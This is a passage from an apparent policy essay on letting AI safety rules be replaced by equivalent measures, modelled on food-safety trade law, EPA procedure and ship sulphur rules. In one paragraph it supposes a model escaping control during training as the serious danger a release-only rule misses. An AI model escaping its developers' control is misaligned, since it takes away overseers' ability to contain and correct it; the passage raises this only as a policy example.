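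The agreement can still settle who makes the judgement. Rival governments would probably refuse good substitutes, as food importers do, while a government judging its own developers would be in the position of a flag state. An independent panel would be better. It should follow the EPA's procedure, in which the applicant bears the burden of proof and others can object to the evidence, although some evidence about weapons would have to stay confidential. Where the panel can't measure the effect, it should ask for a substitute that looks clearly better, because one that looks equal could easily be worse. It should also approve the substitute for only a limited number of new models, so that developers know from the start that they may have to change again.

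### The wrong risk

Substitution works best for an ineffective measure, because the rule's aim is still right. The trial with non-experts has the same purpose as the old biology tests, which are easy to improve on because every new model passes them.

Replacing a measure can also help when it costs too much, if a cheaper one gives the same protection. Shipowners found a cheaper way to limit sulphur pollution, at least in the air. If the required level of protection is itself too demanding, an equivalent measure won't help much, because it has to reach the same level.

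Equivalent replacement is poorly suited to correcting a rule aimed at the wrong risk, because any new measure is judged against the old rule's aim. Suppose a country has the release-only rule described earlier, but the serious danger is a model escaping control during training. The country could replace one set of release tests with another for years, and every replacement would pass. A rule about containment during training would fail, even if it would prevent far more harm, because it does nothing about how customers use a model. To drop the release tests, the country would need the justified-retrogression procedure.

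Drafters could get around this by defining the aim broadly, for example as reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI. A containment rule might then count as a substitute for release tests. But that would bring back the problem of comparing whole packages of rules, because the panel would have to weigh fewer escapes against more misuse. The food-safety agreement is narrower. As Delev and Greaves Siew read Article 4, it requires countries to accept equivalent individual measures but lets them choose whether to recognise whole systems. Regulators still can't agree whether a scrubber is a fair exchange for cleaner fuel, even though chemists can measure the pollution from both.
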